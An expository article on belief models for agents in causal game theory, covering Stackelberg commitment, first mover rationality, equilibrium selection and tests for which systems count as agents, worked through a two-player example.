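# Belief models for agents: who is believed to be an agent, and what each is believed to want

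## Games, causal models and best responses

A belief model lists the parts of a situation that an agent believes to be agents, and the utility function (roughly, the goal) it believes each one has. An agent that plans around others needs such a list because the reaction to its plan depends on who will react and what they want. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), a paper on when a group of agents counts as a single agent, introduced the term in an appendix. The definition draws on game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on the choices of others, and on causal modelling, which studies what happens to a system when someone changes part of it.

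### Utility, policies and equilibrium

Game theory represents what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent ranks its options by expected utility, the average of these numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. Adding the same amount to all of an agent's numbers doesn't change its choices.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the agent can observe. Game theorists often call this a strategy. A policy is pure if all its probabilities are 0 or 1, and mixed otherwise. If an agent observes nothing before it acts, its policy is a single probability distribution over its actions.

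*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) defines an agent's policy as a best response if, with the other agents' policies held fixed, its expected utility is at least as high as that of every other policy open to the agent. An agent may have several best responses, because policies can tie. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the rest. No agent in a Nash equilibrium can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs.

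### A game in which commitment pays

Player S chooses Up or Down, player F chooses Left or Right, and neither sees the other's choice. Each cell of the table lists S's payoff first and F's second.

| | F: Left | F: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **S: Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **S: Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Up is better for S whatever F does. S gets 2 instead of 1 if F plays Left, and 4 instead of 3 if F plays Right. Game theorists call such an action strictly dominant. F does better with Left if S plays Up, and with Right if S plays Down. If F knows S's payoffs, it can work out that S will play Up, so its best response is Left. Up-Left is the only Nash equilibrium, where S gets 2 and F gets 1.

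S would prefer Down-Right, which gives it 3 and leaves F no worse off, and S can reach that outcome if it can bind itself. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, analyses the same game with each of S's payoffs lowered by one, which doesn't change either player's choices. He reasons backwards from F's move. With the payoffs used here, if S commits to Up, F answers Left and S gets 2. If S commits to Down, F answers Right and S gets 3. S therefore commits to Down, because playing Down lowers its payoff by 1 in either column, while F's switch from Left to Right raises it by 2 in either row.

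A game of this kind, in which a leader commits to a policy and followers observe it and respond, is a Stackelberg game. The textbook case is two firms competing on quantity, where one may gain a good deal by fixing its output before the other moves. Conitzer stresses that the commitment has to be absolute and that the follower has to see it before moving. If S only announced Down, S would still gain 1 by going back to Up, whatever F did, so F would expect Up and play Left.

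The general definition must also cover the case where the follower is indifferent between best responses. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) defines a strong Stackelberg equilibrium as one in which the follower plays a best response to the leader's commitment, breaking ties in the leader's favour, and the leader chooses its commitment expecting this. The tie-breaking rule is an optimistic assumption on the leader's part. It doesn't matter when S can only commit to Up or to Down, because F then has a single best response to each.

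Commitment does not help in every game. Conitzer notes that in a two-player game where one side's gain is always the other's loss, the best mixed strategies to commit to are the leader's Nash equilibrium strategies. S can gain from commitment because its interests and F's are only partly opposed.

Adding commitment can be seen as changing the game or as changing how the original game is solved. Conitzer's impression is that most game theorists would take the first view and see the version with commitment as a different game, with a different order of moves. He argues that, at least for mixed commitments, it is worth studying the solution directly on the original payoff table. The belief model belongs to the second kind of approach, which keeps the description of the situation the same and changes how the agent chooses.

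### Causal models and influence diagrams

A structural causal model consists of variables and a rule for each one. The rule computes the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for whatever the model leaves out. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. The rules and a probability distribution over the noise terms together determine the probability of every combination of values and the effects of interventions. To find what happens if someone holds a valve open, one replaces the valve's rule with the constant "open" and recomputes everything downstream, while everything upstream stays the same.

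Influence diagrams add an agent by including decision nodes and utility nodes alongside chance nodes, which behave like ordinary variables. A decision node has no rule until the agent supplies one, called a policy. An arrow into a decision node marks information the agent has when it decides.

A multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, has decision and utility nodes for several agents. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch developed MAIDs as an efficient way to represent and solve games. In a standard example, a worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university, and a firm's hiring system then decides whether to offer a job. The hiring system can observe the worker's education but not temperament, so the diagram has no arrow from temperament to the hiring decision. Once every agent has a policy, the diagram becomes an ordinary probabilistic model, from which one can calculate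 each agent's expected utility.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) calls a MAID a "causal game" if all its arrows stand for causes, which is not required of MAIDs in general. Because its arrows are causal, a causal game also covers interventions.

The example of S and F is a causal game with four nodes, two for decisions and two for payoffs, and arrows from both decisions to both payoffs. No arrow joins the decisions. Adding an arrow from S's decision to F's can represent a commitment to Up or to Down. F's policy then needs two entries, one for each action F might see S take.

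This device fails when the leader commits to a mixed strategy, because the follower then sees only the probabilities. As Conitzer explains, a leader gains nothing by tossing a coin to decide which action to commit to, because the follower sees how the coin landed. An arrow between the two decisions likewise conveys the action S took, but F has to respond to S's policy, so the policy must itself be a variable in the model.

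### Mechanised models

A mechanised model gives every node a mechanism variable, which determines how the node gets its value. For a decision node, the mechanism variable is the policy. For a chance node, it is the node's probability distribution given its causes, and for a payoff node, it is the payoff table. Arrows can then run between mechanism variables. In the hiring example, the worker and the firm may both want to base their policies on how common hard-working people are, so arrows lead from that probability to both policies.

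Arrows between mechanism variables, unlike those between nodes, may form loops. For example, the worker's best policy depends on the firm's, and the firm's on the worker's. Because of these loops, one cannot compute the mechanism variables one after another and must treat their rules as simultaneous equations. A solution is a setting of all the mechanism variables that satisfies every equation. There may be one solution, many or none.

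Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with the battle of the sexes game. Two players want to spend the evening together, but the first prefers the opera and the second prefers football. Each gets 2 for meeting at their own favourite place, 1 for meeting at the other place, and 0 if they don't meet. When both players best-respond, the system has three solutions. In one, both go to the opera. In another, both go to the football. In the last, the first player picks the opera with probability 2/3 and the second picks it with probability 1/3. These are the game's three Nash equilibria.

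A solution is a state in which all the agents' policies are consistent with one another. It does not specify how the agents would reach that state, or whether they would. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not naturally represent learning, and that learning algorithms can cycle without reaching an equilibrium.

### Rationality relations and agents

The equation for a policy requires an assumption about how the agent chooses, which Hammond and colleagues express as a rationality relation. An agent's *context* is the settings of all mechanism variables except the agent's own. For each context, a rationality relation lists the policies that an agent of a given kind could adopt. It must list at least one, and it may list several, since an agent can be indifferent between policies.

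Best response is the main example. For an agent with utility function U in context c, the relation contains a policy π exactly when

E[U | π, c] ≥ E[U | π′, c] for every policy π′ available to the agent.

A relation might instead admit every policy within some small margin of the best, which is one way to describe agents with limited ability to calculate. Hammond and colleagues point out that a relation could even describe agents that choose the worst available policy, though it would be hard to call that rational.

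The two papers differ in the technical detail of what governs the policy variable. In the 2023 framework it is the rationality relation itself, so several policies can remain open in a given context. Jørgensen and colleagues use a function, which must return a single policy. They count the mechanism variable as an agent with respect to a rationality relation and a utility function if, in every context, the function returns a policy that the relation allows.

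The condition is demanding because it must hold "in every context", including situations that never arise in any solution. F is therefore a best-responding agent only if it would also respond well to policies that S will never adopt. The condition is also weak in one respect, since a constant utility function makes any node an agent under best response. A useful test of agency has to exclude such cases. Jørgensen and colleagues do not claim that their definition fully captures the philosophical concept of agency.

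They also treat utility a little differently from the MAID tradition. Their utility function takes the values of the nodes and returns a number, and it need not be a node itself, because two agents may care about the same thing in opposite ways. If one wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and the other wants as few as possible, their utility nodes would be logically dependent, but causal models assume that separate mechanisms can vary independently.

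### The game of S and F as a mechanised model

Let *p* be S's policy, the probability that S plays Up, and let *q* be F's policy, the probability that F plays Left. Each decision node has a noise term, a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. S plays Up if its number is at most *p* and Down otherwise, and F plays Left if its number is at most *q* and Right otherwise. The mechanism variables of the payoff nodes hold the payoffs from the table and do not depend on anything else. Working out the averages gives

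S's expected utility = 3 + *p* − 2*q*

F's expected utility = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

S's expected utility rises with *p* whatever *q* is, so S's best response in every context is *p* = 1. F's best response is *q* = 1 when *p* is above one half and *q* = 0 when *p* is below it. When *p* is exactly one half, F is indifferent between all values of *q*. A function for F's policy must return some value there, but which one it returns does not affect the solution, because S's equation requires *p* = 1. The system has one solution, *p* = 1 and *q* = 1, which is the Nash equilibrium Up-Left.

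We represent S's commitment to Down by intervening on S's policy to fix it at *p* = 0. In the terms of *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024), this replaces S's rationality relation with one that allows only *p* = 0. F's equation still holds and gives *q* = 0. The solution is now Down-Right, with payoffs of 3 for S and 1 for F.

The result would be different if the intervention came after both players had chosen their policies. Forcing S to play Down then would leave F's policy at *q* = 1, so the outcome would be Down-Left, where S gets 1 and F gets 0. Kenton and colleagues' *Discovering Agents* (2022) calls the earlier kind of intervention pre-policy and this kind post-policy. Down gives S 3 under the pre-policy intervention and 1 under the post-policy one, only because F can adapt to the first. Hammond and colleagues add that the distinction depends on what information the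 agents have when they choose their policies, not on the order of play.

Their hiring example works the same way. Suppose half of all workers are hard-working, and a lottery that the firm knows about sends a random half of all workers to university. A degree then carries no information about temperament, and the firm's best response is to offer everyone a job, which gives the worker an expected utility of 4.25. No Nash equilibrium of the original game contains the lottery policy, just as none contains *p* = 0 in the game of S and F.

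An intervention from outside shows what S would get by committing to Down, but it doesn't explain how S could reach that choice by its own reasoning. A best responder will never choose Down, because it takes *q* as given. For the same reason, it doesn't need a belief model. As long as *q* stays fixed, S can ignore any change in F's payoffs, so Jørgensen and colleagues draw no arrow from one player's payoffs to the other player's policy. F's payoffs start to matter to S when S expects *q* to change with *p*. Hammond and colleagues assume that all agents know these payoffs and the game's other parameters, and they set aside the complications of dropping that assumption.

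## The definition of a belief model and the first mover's choice

S can expect *q* to change with *p* only if it assumes that F is an agent and has certain goals. Jørgensen and colleagues collect such assumptions in a belief model. They use it to define first mover rationality, the choice of an agent that expects others to adapt to its policy.

### The two definitions

The notation puts a tilde on mechanism variables. S̃ is S's policy variable, F̃ is F's, and Ṽ is the set of all mechanism variables, which includes the payoff tables. In lightly simplified form, Definition 18 states that a belief model for S̃ is a pair (Ã, 𝒰), where

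- Ã = (Ã₁, …, Ãₙ) is a list of distinct members of Ṽ, none of which is S̃
- 𝒰 = (U₁, …, Uₙ) is a list of utility functions, one for each member of Ã.

S believes that each variable in the list Ã is the policy of an agent, and that the agent with policy Ãᵢ maximises Uᵢ. S treats every variable not in Ã as a non-agent. S's own utility function, U, is not part of the belief model. The list may be empty, and the beliefs may be false. An agent that controls two decisions has to appear in the list twice, with the same utility function each time.

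In the running game, an accurate belief model for S has one entry in each list. Ã contains F̃, and U₁ is the value of F's payoff node. F's payoff table is a mechanism variable, so S takes it from the context. The belief model adds only that F is an agent and that F maximises the payoff in that table.

Definition 19 starts from a belief model, S's utility function U and a context *c*. A policy *s* is first mover rational for S in *c* if it is S's part of a setting *v* that maximises E_v[U] over a set R. Here E_v[U] is S's expected utility when all mechanism variables take their settings in *v*. R contains the settings *v* that meet two conditions:

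- *v* agrees with *c* on every mechanism variable outside Ã
- for each *i*, the setting of Ãᵢ in *v* is a best response, under Uᵢ, to the rest of *v*.

The condition on non-agents needs a small correction. In the version dated 30 April 2026, it covers every mechanism variable outside Ã, including S̃, because S cannot list itself. But a context has no setting for S̃. Jørgensen and colleagues represent a setting as a set of labelled values, so the set *v* gives for these variables, which includes a value for S̃, can never equal the set *c* gives, which does not. Taken literally, the condition leaves R empty whatever S believes, and no policy is ever first mover rational.

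The condition should therefore apply to the variables outside Ã *other than S̃*. Jørgensen and colleagues almost certainly intend this, because they explain the condition as "non-agents do not respond by altering their distributions", and in their example the deciding agent can choose any of its policies.

### Running the definition as a procedure

With that correction, S can apply the definition. It holds the non-agents at *c*₀, their settings in the context, and works out how the believed agents would respond to each of its own policies *s*. If there is only one believed agent, S looks for that agent's best responses to *s*. If there are several, each must best respond to the others as well as to S, so their joint best responses are the Nash equilibria of the game among them with S's policy fixed at *s*.

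Write B(*s*, *c*₀) for the set of joint best responses to *s*. S calculates its own expected utility for each combination of a policy *s* and a response *a* in B(*s*, *c*₀), and chooses the policy from the best combination. In symbols, the first mover rational policies are

FM(*c*) = argmax over *s* of [ max over *a* in B(*s*, *c*₀) of E[U | *s*, *a*, *c*₀] ].

This is Definition 19 rearranged. A combination is best overall exactly when S likes no other response to *s* better and no other policy allows a combination that S likes better.

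Suppose S and F can only use pure policies, and S has the accurate belief model. The non-agents are the two payoff tables.

| S's policy | F's best response | S's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Up (*p* = 1) | Left (*q* = 1) | 2 |
| Down (*p* = 0) | Right (*q* = 0) | 3 |

R contains these two combinations, and S chooses Down.

Conitzer's reasoning about commitment gives the same numbers, but here the game is unchanged and neither player sees the other's choice. The only difference from the earlier mechanised model is the function that sets S's policy. With these payoff tables, it now returns *p* = 0 whatever *q* is. F's function is still best response, so the only solution is *p* = 0 and *q* = 0, which gives S 3 and F 1. S now reaches by its own reasoning an outcome that previously required an outside intervention on its policy.

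S is not best-responding in this solution, since Up would give it 4 with *q* fixed at 0. S stays with Down because it expects F to move to Left if *p* rises to 1, and F's function does behave that way. The definition includes no way for F to find out S's policy. Whether *q* follows *p* depends on F's mechanism, and S can be right or wrong about it.

### With an empty list, first mover rationality is best response

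Two general results follow from Definition 19 in a few lines, although Jørgensen and colleagues state neither of them.

Suppose S believes that nothing else in its world is an agent. Then *n* = 0, and the best-response condition has nothing to apply to. The condition on non-agents fixes every mechanism variable except S̃ at its setting in *c*, so R consists of *c* combined with each of S's policies. *s* is therefore first mover rational exactly when no other policy gives S a higher expected utility in *c*, which is when *s* is a best response. The two rationality relations thus coincide in every context. In the running game, S takes F's policy as fixed, like the payoff table, so it plays Up and gets 2, as in the Nash equilibrium.

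A best responder need not believe that it is the only agent. In ordinary game theory, a player can know that F is an agent, and know what F wants, and still hold *q* fixed because F cannot notice a change in *p*. A belief model cannot express this position, because putting F on the list means that S believes both that F is an agent and that F adapts to S's policy. The two beliefs go together naturally in the framework of Jørgensen and colleagues, where an agent's policy has to be rational in every context, and so for every policy S might have.

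### S ignores the actual policies of the agents it lists

When the list has at least one entry, the actual policies of the listed agents are part of the context, but they do not affect what S does. If two contexts *c* and *c*′ differ only in the settings of variables in Ã, they have the same non-agent settings *c*₀. For each *s*, the set B(*s*, *c*₀) is therefore the same in both contexts, and so is S's expected utility from each combination. It follows that FM(*c*) = FM(*c*′).

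In the paper's example of two agents with a shared utility function, each agent's policy function takes the other's policy as one of its inputs, but the formula for the output uses a predicted policy instead.

In the running game, S plays Down whether *q* is 0 or 1. If F's policy is fixed at Left, S expects 3 but gets 1, while a best responder would get 2. The context states that *q* = 1, but S ignores this because it expects *q* to change once *p* does.

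The arrows between mechanism variables change too. When both players best-respond, each player's policy has an arrow from the other's policy and one from the player's own payoff table. If S becomes a first mover with the accurate belief model, S's policy loses its arrow from F's policy and gains one from F's payoff table, because S needs that table to predict F. This removes the loop between the policies, so one can compute S's policy from the two payoff tables and then F's policy from S's. S comes first in this order of computation, although neither player acts before the other.

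### Which best response S counts on

*Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025) notes that a leader in a Stackelberg game has to decide which of the follower's best responses it believes the follower will choose. Definition 18 does not represent this belief about another agent, and Definition 19 makes the same assumption for every S. It maximises over S's policy and the believed agents' policies together, so whenever the believed agents have several joint best responses, S assumes they will choose the one S prefers. This is optimistic selection, the tie-breaking rule of the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

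Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2018), in *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers*, write down an optimistic problem of the same form for one leader and several followers. They stress that the problem is optimistic because the leader maximises over the followers' policies as well as its own.

With pure policies, the rule makes no difference to the running game under the accurate belief model, because F has a single best response to each of S's policies. It does matter with mixed policies, because S's best commitment then leaves F indifferent. The rule also matters a great deal if S believes that F has a constant utility function. Every policy of F's is then a best response to everything, so under the definition S predicts that F will choose whichever policy S prefers, even though S believes only that F is indifferent. S therefore expects F to play Right,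 chooses Up and expects a payoff of 4. If F in fact has the payoffs in the table, F plays Left and S gets 2.

A more serious objection arises when there are several followers. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026) argue in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* that the standard formulation lets the leader select the followers' equilibrium, although the followers may have no reason to play it. The leader's preferred equilibrium may even be worse for every follower than some other equilibrium.

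Their example has one leader and two followers, each with the actions 0 and 1. The followers get nothing unless their actions match. If the leader plays 0, each follower gets 2 when both play 0, and 3 when both play 1. If the leader plays 1, each follower gets 1 when both play 0, and 100 when both play 1. The leader loses the sum of the followers' payoffs. Whichever action the leader plays, the followers have two equilibria in pure policies. The leader's utility in each is as follows.

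| Leader's action | Both followers play 0 | Both followers play 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −6 |
| 1 | −2 | −200 |

An optimistic leader chooses 1 and expects −2. The followers can then choose between an equilibrium that gives them 1 each and one that gives them 100 each, and Li and colleagues take it as obvious that they will choose the second, which leaves the leader with −200. The leader could have guaranteed itself at least −6 by playing 0.

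This leader has made no mistake under Definition 18. It can list both followers, assign each the right utility function, and correctly believe that they will best-respond to its policy and to each other. Its choice under Definition 19 still leads to −200. An accurate belief model therefore does not guarantee an accurate prediction when the believed agents have more than one equilibrium.

Li and colleagues accept optimism for a single follower because all of its best responses are worth the same to it, so it might as well choose the one the leader prefers. This is a reasonable convention, though an indifferent follower has no more reason to help the leader than to hurt it. How the follower breaks ties does not matter in the paper's own example, where each agent expects one follower with the same utility function as the agent. Any responses that tie for the follower therefore also tie for the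 agent.

An alternative is pessimistic selection, where S assumes the worst of the joint best responses to each of its policies and chooses the policy whose worst case is best. In the example of Li and colleagues, a pessimistic leader plays 0. *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* treats the optimistic and pessimistic rules as extremes and prefers formulations between them. Coniglio and colleagues use the two rules to bound the leader's utility, whatever equilibrium the followers play. They don't suppose that followers would really agree on the leader's best or worst equilibrium.

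A pessimistic version of Definition 19 would also have a problem, because a relation that admits only the best policy admits none when no best policy exists. Coniglio and colleagues show that the pessimistic problem can have a supremum but no maximum, so the leader can get arbitrarily close to some value, but no policy reaches it. This happens in the running game with mixed policies.

Li and colleagues mention a third possibility in a footnote. If the leader has information about which equilibrium the followers are likely to select, it should use that prediction instead of assuming the worst case. A belief model would then need a third component, a rule that assigns one joint best response to each of S's policies. This seems the most natural fix, since it would make the optimism of Definition 19 just one of the beliefs S could hold.

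### When the believed agents have no joint best response

Definition 9 of the same paper requires a rationality relation to be total, meaning it allows at least one policy in each context. First mover rationality can fail this requirement even after the correction to the condition on non-agents. The following examples are not in the paper.

Suppose S lists two agents, A and B, and believes they are playing matching pennies. Each chooses Heads or Tails. A wins 1 from B if the choices match, and B wins 1 from A if they differ. Suppose also that policies are deterministic, as in the shared-utility example of Jørgensen and colleagues, and that nothing S does affects these payoffs. Whatever A and B choose, the loser would do better by switching, so they have no joint best response to any of S's policies. R is therefore empty, and no policy is first mover rational for S.

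A partial failure can be worse, because nothing signals it. In one example, S chooses between Stay and Leave. If S plays Stay, A and B play matching pennies, and S gets 10 whatever they do. If S plays Leave, Heads is better for both A and B whatever the other does, and S gets 0. A and B have no joint best response to Stay, so R contains no combination that includes it. The only combination left is Leave with two Heads, so the definition requires S to leave. S gets 0 instead of a guaranteed 10 because it has no prediction of how A and B would play after Stay, even though their play wouldn't affect its payoff.

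Mixed policies remove the difficulty in most ordinary cases. Coniglio and colleagues note that every finite game given by a payoff table has a mixed Nash equilibrium but may not have a pure one. In the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies, both players choose Heads with probability one half. Hammond and colleagues give a more general version for influence diagrams, due to Koller and Milch. An equilibrium exists if each agent has sufficient recall, meaning that the agent's own decisions don't depend on one another in a loop. Definition 18 treats each listed variable as a separate agent with a single decision, so no believed agent can have such a loop.

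First mover rationality is therefore total if every node has finitely many values, S and the believed agents can use any mixed policy, and S lists only decision nodes. Each of S's policies then has at least one joint best response. The set R is closed and bounded, and S's expected utility varies continuously over it, so some combination in R maximizes it. This argument relies on optimistic selection. Under pessimistic selection, a maximum may not exist, for the reason Coniglio and colleagues give.

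Li and colleagues also worry that the followers may have no equilibrium, and they use approximate equilibria, in which no follower can gain more than a small amount by changing its policy. This helps in many games, but not in matching pennies with deterministic policies, where the loser always gains 2 by switching.

But mixed policies make S's calculation harder. According to Coniglio and colleagues, a leader whose followers play pure policies can solve the optimistic problem in time that grows polynomially with the size of the game. If two or more followers can mix, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a rough approximation in general. S's problem therefore has a solution when policies can be mixed, which it may not have with pure policies, but S may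 be unable to find it.

### What a belief model leaves out

A belief model has no probabilities. S either lists a node as an agent or leaves it off, and it gives each listed agent exactly one utility function. If S is fairly confident that F wants the payoffs in the table but suspects that F might want something else, the model cannot record that suspicion. It also cannot record doubt about the non-agents, because Definition 19 takes their settings directly from the context. S can therefore be wrong about what F maximises, but not about the numbers in F's payoff table.

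A belief model also does not specify what kind of rationality the other agents have. Definition 19 assumes that they all best respond exactly. The framework does not require this assumption, because rationality relations can represent other decision procedures. Jørgensen and colleagues note that these include learning rules that follow a gradient. The definition could be generalised by adding a rationality relation for each listed agent.

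Another example from Li and colleagues shows how much can depend on exactness. Two followers choose numbers *a*₁ and *a*₂, zero or greater, and each receives

*x* = [*a*₁ / (1 + *a*₁)] × [*a*₂ / (1 + *a*₂)].

If one follower chooses a positive number, the other has no best response, because a larger number is always slightly better. The only exact equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives *x* = 0. The leader chooses *a*₀ and receives 4*a*₀ − *a*₀² − 2*a*₀*x*. If it expects *x* = 0, it chooses 2 and expects to receive 4. But followers that accept a payoff within a tiny margin of the best possible can both choose very large numbers, which brings *x* close to 1 and leaves a leader that chose 2 with almost nothing. Li and colleagues show that a leader that allows for such followers can guarantee itself at most 1, however small the margin.

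A belief model also leaves out the other agents' own belief models. Each believed agent gives a best response to S's policy with everything else held fixed, without considering how S or anyone else might react. Best response is first mover rationality with an empty list, so Definition 19 in effect has S attribute an empty belief model to every agent it lists. If S faces another first mover, it is therefore wrong about how that agent chooses, even if it has the agent's utility function exactly right. Jørgensen and colleagues describe the belief models in their example as accurate, even though both agents there are first movers. They must mean accurate about who is an agent and what each one wants, which is all that a belief model can represent.

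Finally, neither definition includes learning. Neither specifies where S's lists come from or how S revises them. Because S ignores the actual policies of the agents it lists, a failed prediction does not affect its choice. For example, if F's policy is stuck at Left, the model has the solution *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, in which S expects Right and F plays Left. Since this satisfies all the equations, nothing in the model would change S's belief or policy.

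## Believing that something is an agent

When S puts F on its list of agents, S expects F's policy to change when S's policy changes. A device stuck at Left won't change, even if Left is the best reply to everything S has played so far. Before listing F, S has to decide what would make F an agent. S could ask whether F would adapt if its actions had different effects, whether F is easier to predict as a planner than as a mechanism, or whether F's policy is always rational for some utility function. These tests sometimes give different answers, even for something as simple as a thermostat.

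### Adapting to different effects

*Discovering Agents* defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. By this definition, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the flow well, but it isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

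Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The ground is icy, so a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time. If someone lowers the 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start choosing left. If it never found out, it would keep choosing right, and the test couldn't distinguish it from the rock.

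The general procedure holds all mechanism variables fixed except two, varies one and checks whether the other responds. If a node's policy responds to the mechanism of another node, two more checks follow. First, the response should persist when that other node no longer affects anything else, which indicates that the agent cares about it for its own sake. The mouse's response to the ice fails this check, because the mouse has no interest in its position once position makes no difference to the cheese. Second, the response should disappear when the agent's own action no longer affects anything, because the agent then has no reason to adapt. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies the decisions and utilities under several assumptions, including that all agents best-respond in every situation.

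If F's payoffs in the running game changed so that Right became the better reply to Up, an agent would switch to Right, but a device stuck at Left would not. S's policy also determines what F's actions achieve, since Left earns F 1 against Up and 0 against Down, so the test covers the kind of adaptation a first mover relies on.

Whether a thermostat is an agent depends on what one counts as part of it. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, an installed thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the finished policy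 is frozen.

For S, the answer depends on timing. If S plans to rewire a heater that already has a thermostat, it should leave the thermostat off its list. If S is setting a standard that manufacturers will read before they design their next thermostat, it should list that thermostat's policy, because the policy will depend on the standard. With the existing thermostat off its list, S can still predict that the heating will come on when it opens a window, because the thermostat's rule is part of the context and S can work out what the rule does at a lower temperature.

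### Predicting behaviour as a planner's

One can also judge agency from a record of behaviour, without intervening. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some things mechanically and others by their beliefs and desires. They describe a device as a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent as something that mostly takes the best action for some goal. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely can then apply Bayes' rule:

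P(agent | record) = G / (G + D).

G is the probability of the recorded actions under the agent descriptions, averaged over possible goals and error rates. D is the probability of the same actions under the device descriptions, averaged over possible rules.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The balloons were the possible goals. Each device set the next move based on the previous move and whatever was directly in front of the triangle, which allows about 10¹⁴ different deterministic rules. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better prediction.

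| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

A difference of *d* between the columns means odds of e^*d* to 1. For the straight path to the magenta balloon, the odds are about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The odds also favour an agent for the inefficient path, because the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident. Neither description predicts random movement well, but the device description does slightly better, so the probability of an agent is 0.08.

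The result also depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. An agent description with a single fixed goal scored 92.14, worse than the device description's 64.49. When Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal, the agent description scored 30.30.

They place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Their other example is a neural network from AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. The network picks a move directly from the board position. Its weights are a long and apparently arbitrary list, but the network is easy to describe as trying to win at Go. Because it is a finished policy that no longer learns, it would generally fail the test in *Discovering Agents*.

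Kenton and colleagues object that this method considers only what a system actually does, so it can classify an accidentally optimal rock as an agent. They add that it can't work when very few behaviours are possible, because even a device description is then as short as it could be. Both objections apply to the running game. Suppose S has played Up in *n* rounds and F has answered Left every time. With the formulas of Orseau and colleagues, the agent description based on F's payoffs gives this record a probability of 1/(*n* + 1). A device with a fixed but unknown chance of playing Left gives it the same probability, so the observer's probability that F is an agent is still one half after a thousand rounds.

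S can learn more by varying its own policy. Suppose S commits to Up in ten rounds and to Down in ten others, F sees each commitment, and F answers Left to Up and Right to Down. The record now has probability 1/21 if F is an agent, and 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121 if F is a device that can react separately to each commitment. The probability that F is an agent rises to about 0.85. An experimenter testing for adaptation would collect the same observations that distinguish these two descriptions.

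### Rational for some utility function

The definition of agency used with belief models is weaker, since anything counts as an agent if it is assigned a constant utility function, including the device stuck at Left. Jørgensen and colleagues reply that such a description makes no false predictions but is vacuous. They then define a *non-trivial* agent, which must also behave differently in at least two contexts, meaning that the probabilities of the node's values given its direct causes differ between the two.

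The device stuck at Left fails this condition. An installed thermostat also fails, because it follows the same rule in every context. But a thermostat can pass if its designers respond to the context.

The condition still counts too many things as agents. For example, a badly designed device might answer Up with Right and Down with Left, the opposite of the best responses under F's payoffs. If its utility function is constant, every policy is a best response, so the device is an agent. It is a non-trivial agent because its behaviour varies. The same argument applies to any mechanism that responds to anything. A stricter definition would also require the utility function to make at least one available policy suboptimal in some context. Even then, several utility functions may fit the same behaviour, which makes it hard for S to choose one.

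The constant utility function also causes a problem inside a belief model. It ranks all of F's options equally, so on its own it predicts nothing about what F will do. But the optimistic rule for breaking ties turns it into a confident prediction that F will do whatever S prefers.

### One agent or several

S also has to decide how finely to divide the world. This choice matters in *actor-critic* systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. One component, the actor, chooses an action. The other, the critic, predicts the reward each available action will bring. In the simplest case, the action affects some state of the world, which determines the reward. The actor maximises the predicted reward of its chosen action, and the critic minimises the squared difference between that prediction and the actual reward.

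If the actor and the critic are treated as separate agents, neither has the reward as its utility, and a standard graphical method for finding a single agent's incentives suggests that neither has an incentive to influence the state. If the whole system is treated as one agent that maximises reward, it does have that incentive, which matches what these systems do in practice. *Discovering Agents* treats both descriptions as accurate at different levels of detail, and attributes the wrong conclusion to applying a single-agent method to a system with two agents.

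Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the single-agent description is valid for their version of the system. For example, suppose a reward follows only if the state is good, and action 0 leads to the good state with probability 0.2 and action 1 with probability 0.7. An accurate critic scores the actions 0.2 and 0.7, and the actor picks action 1, as a reward maximiser would. If someone swaps the two probabilities, the scores swap too and the actor switches to action 0. The two descriptions give the same action for every such change.

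A first mover that listed only the actor would hold the critic's scores fixed and wrongly predict that the actor stays with action 1 after the swap.

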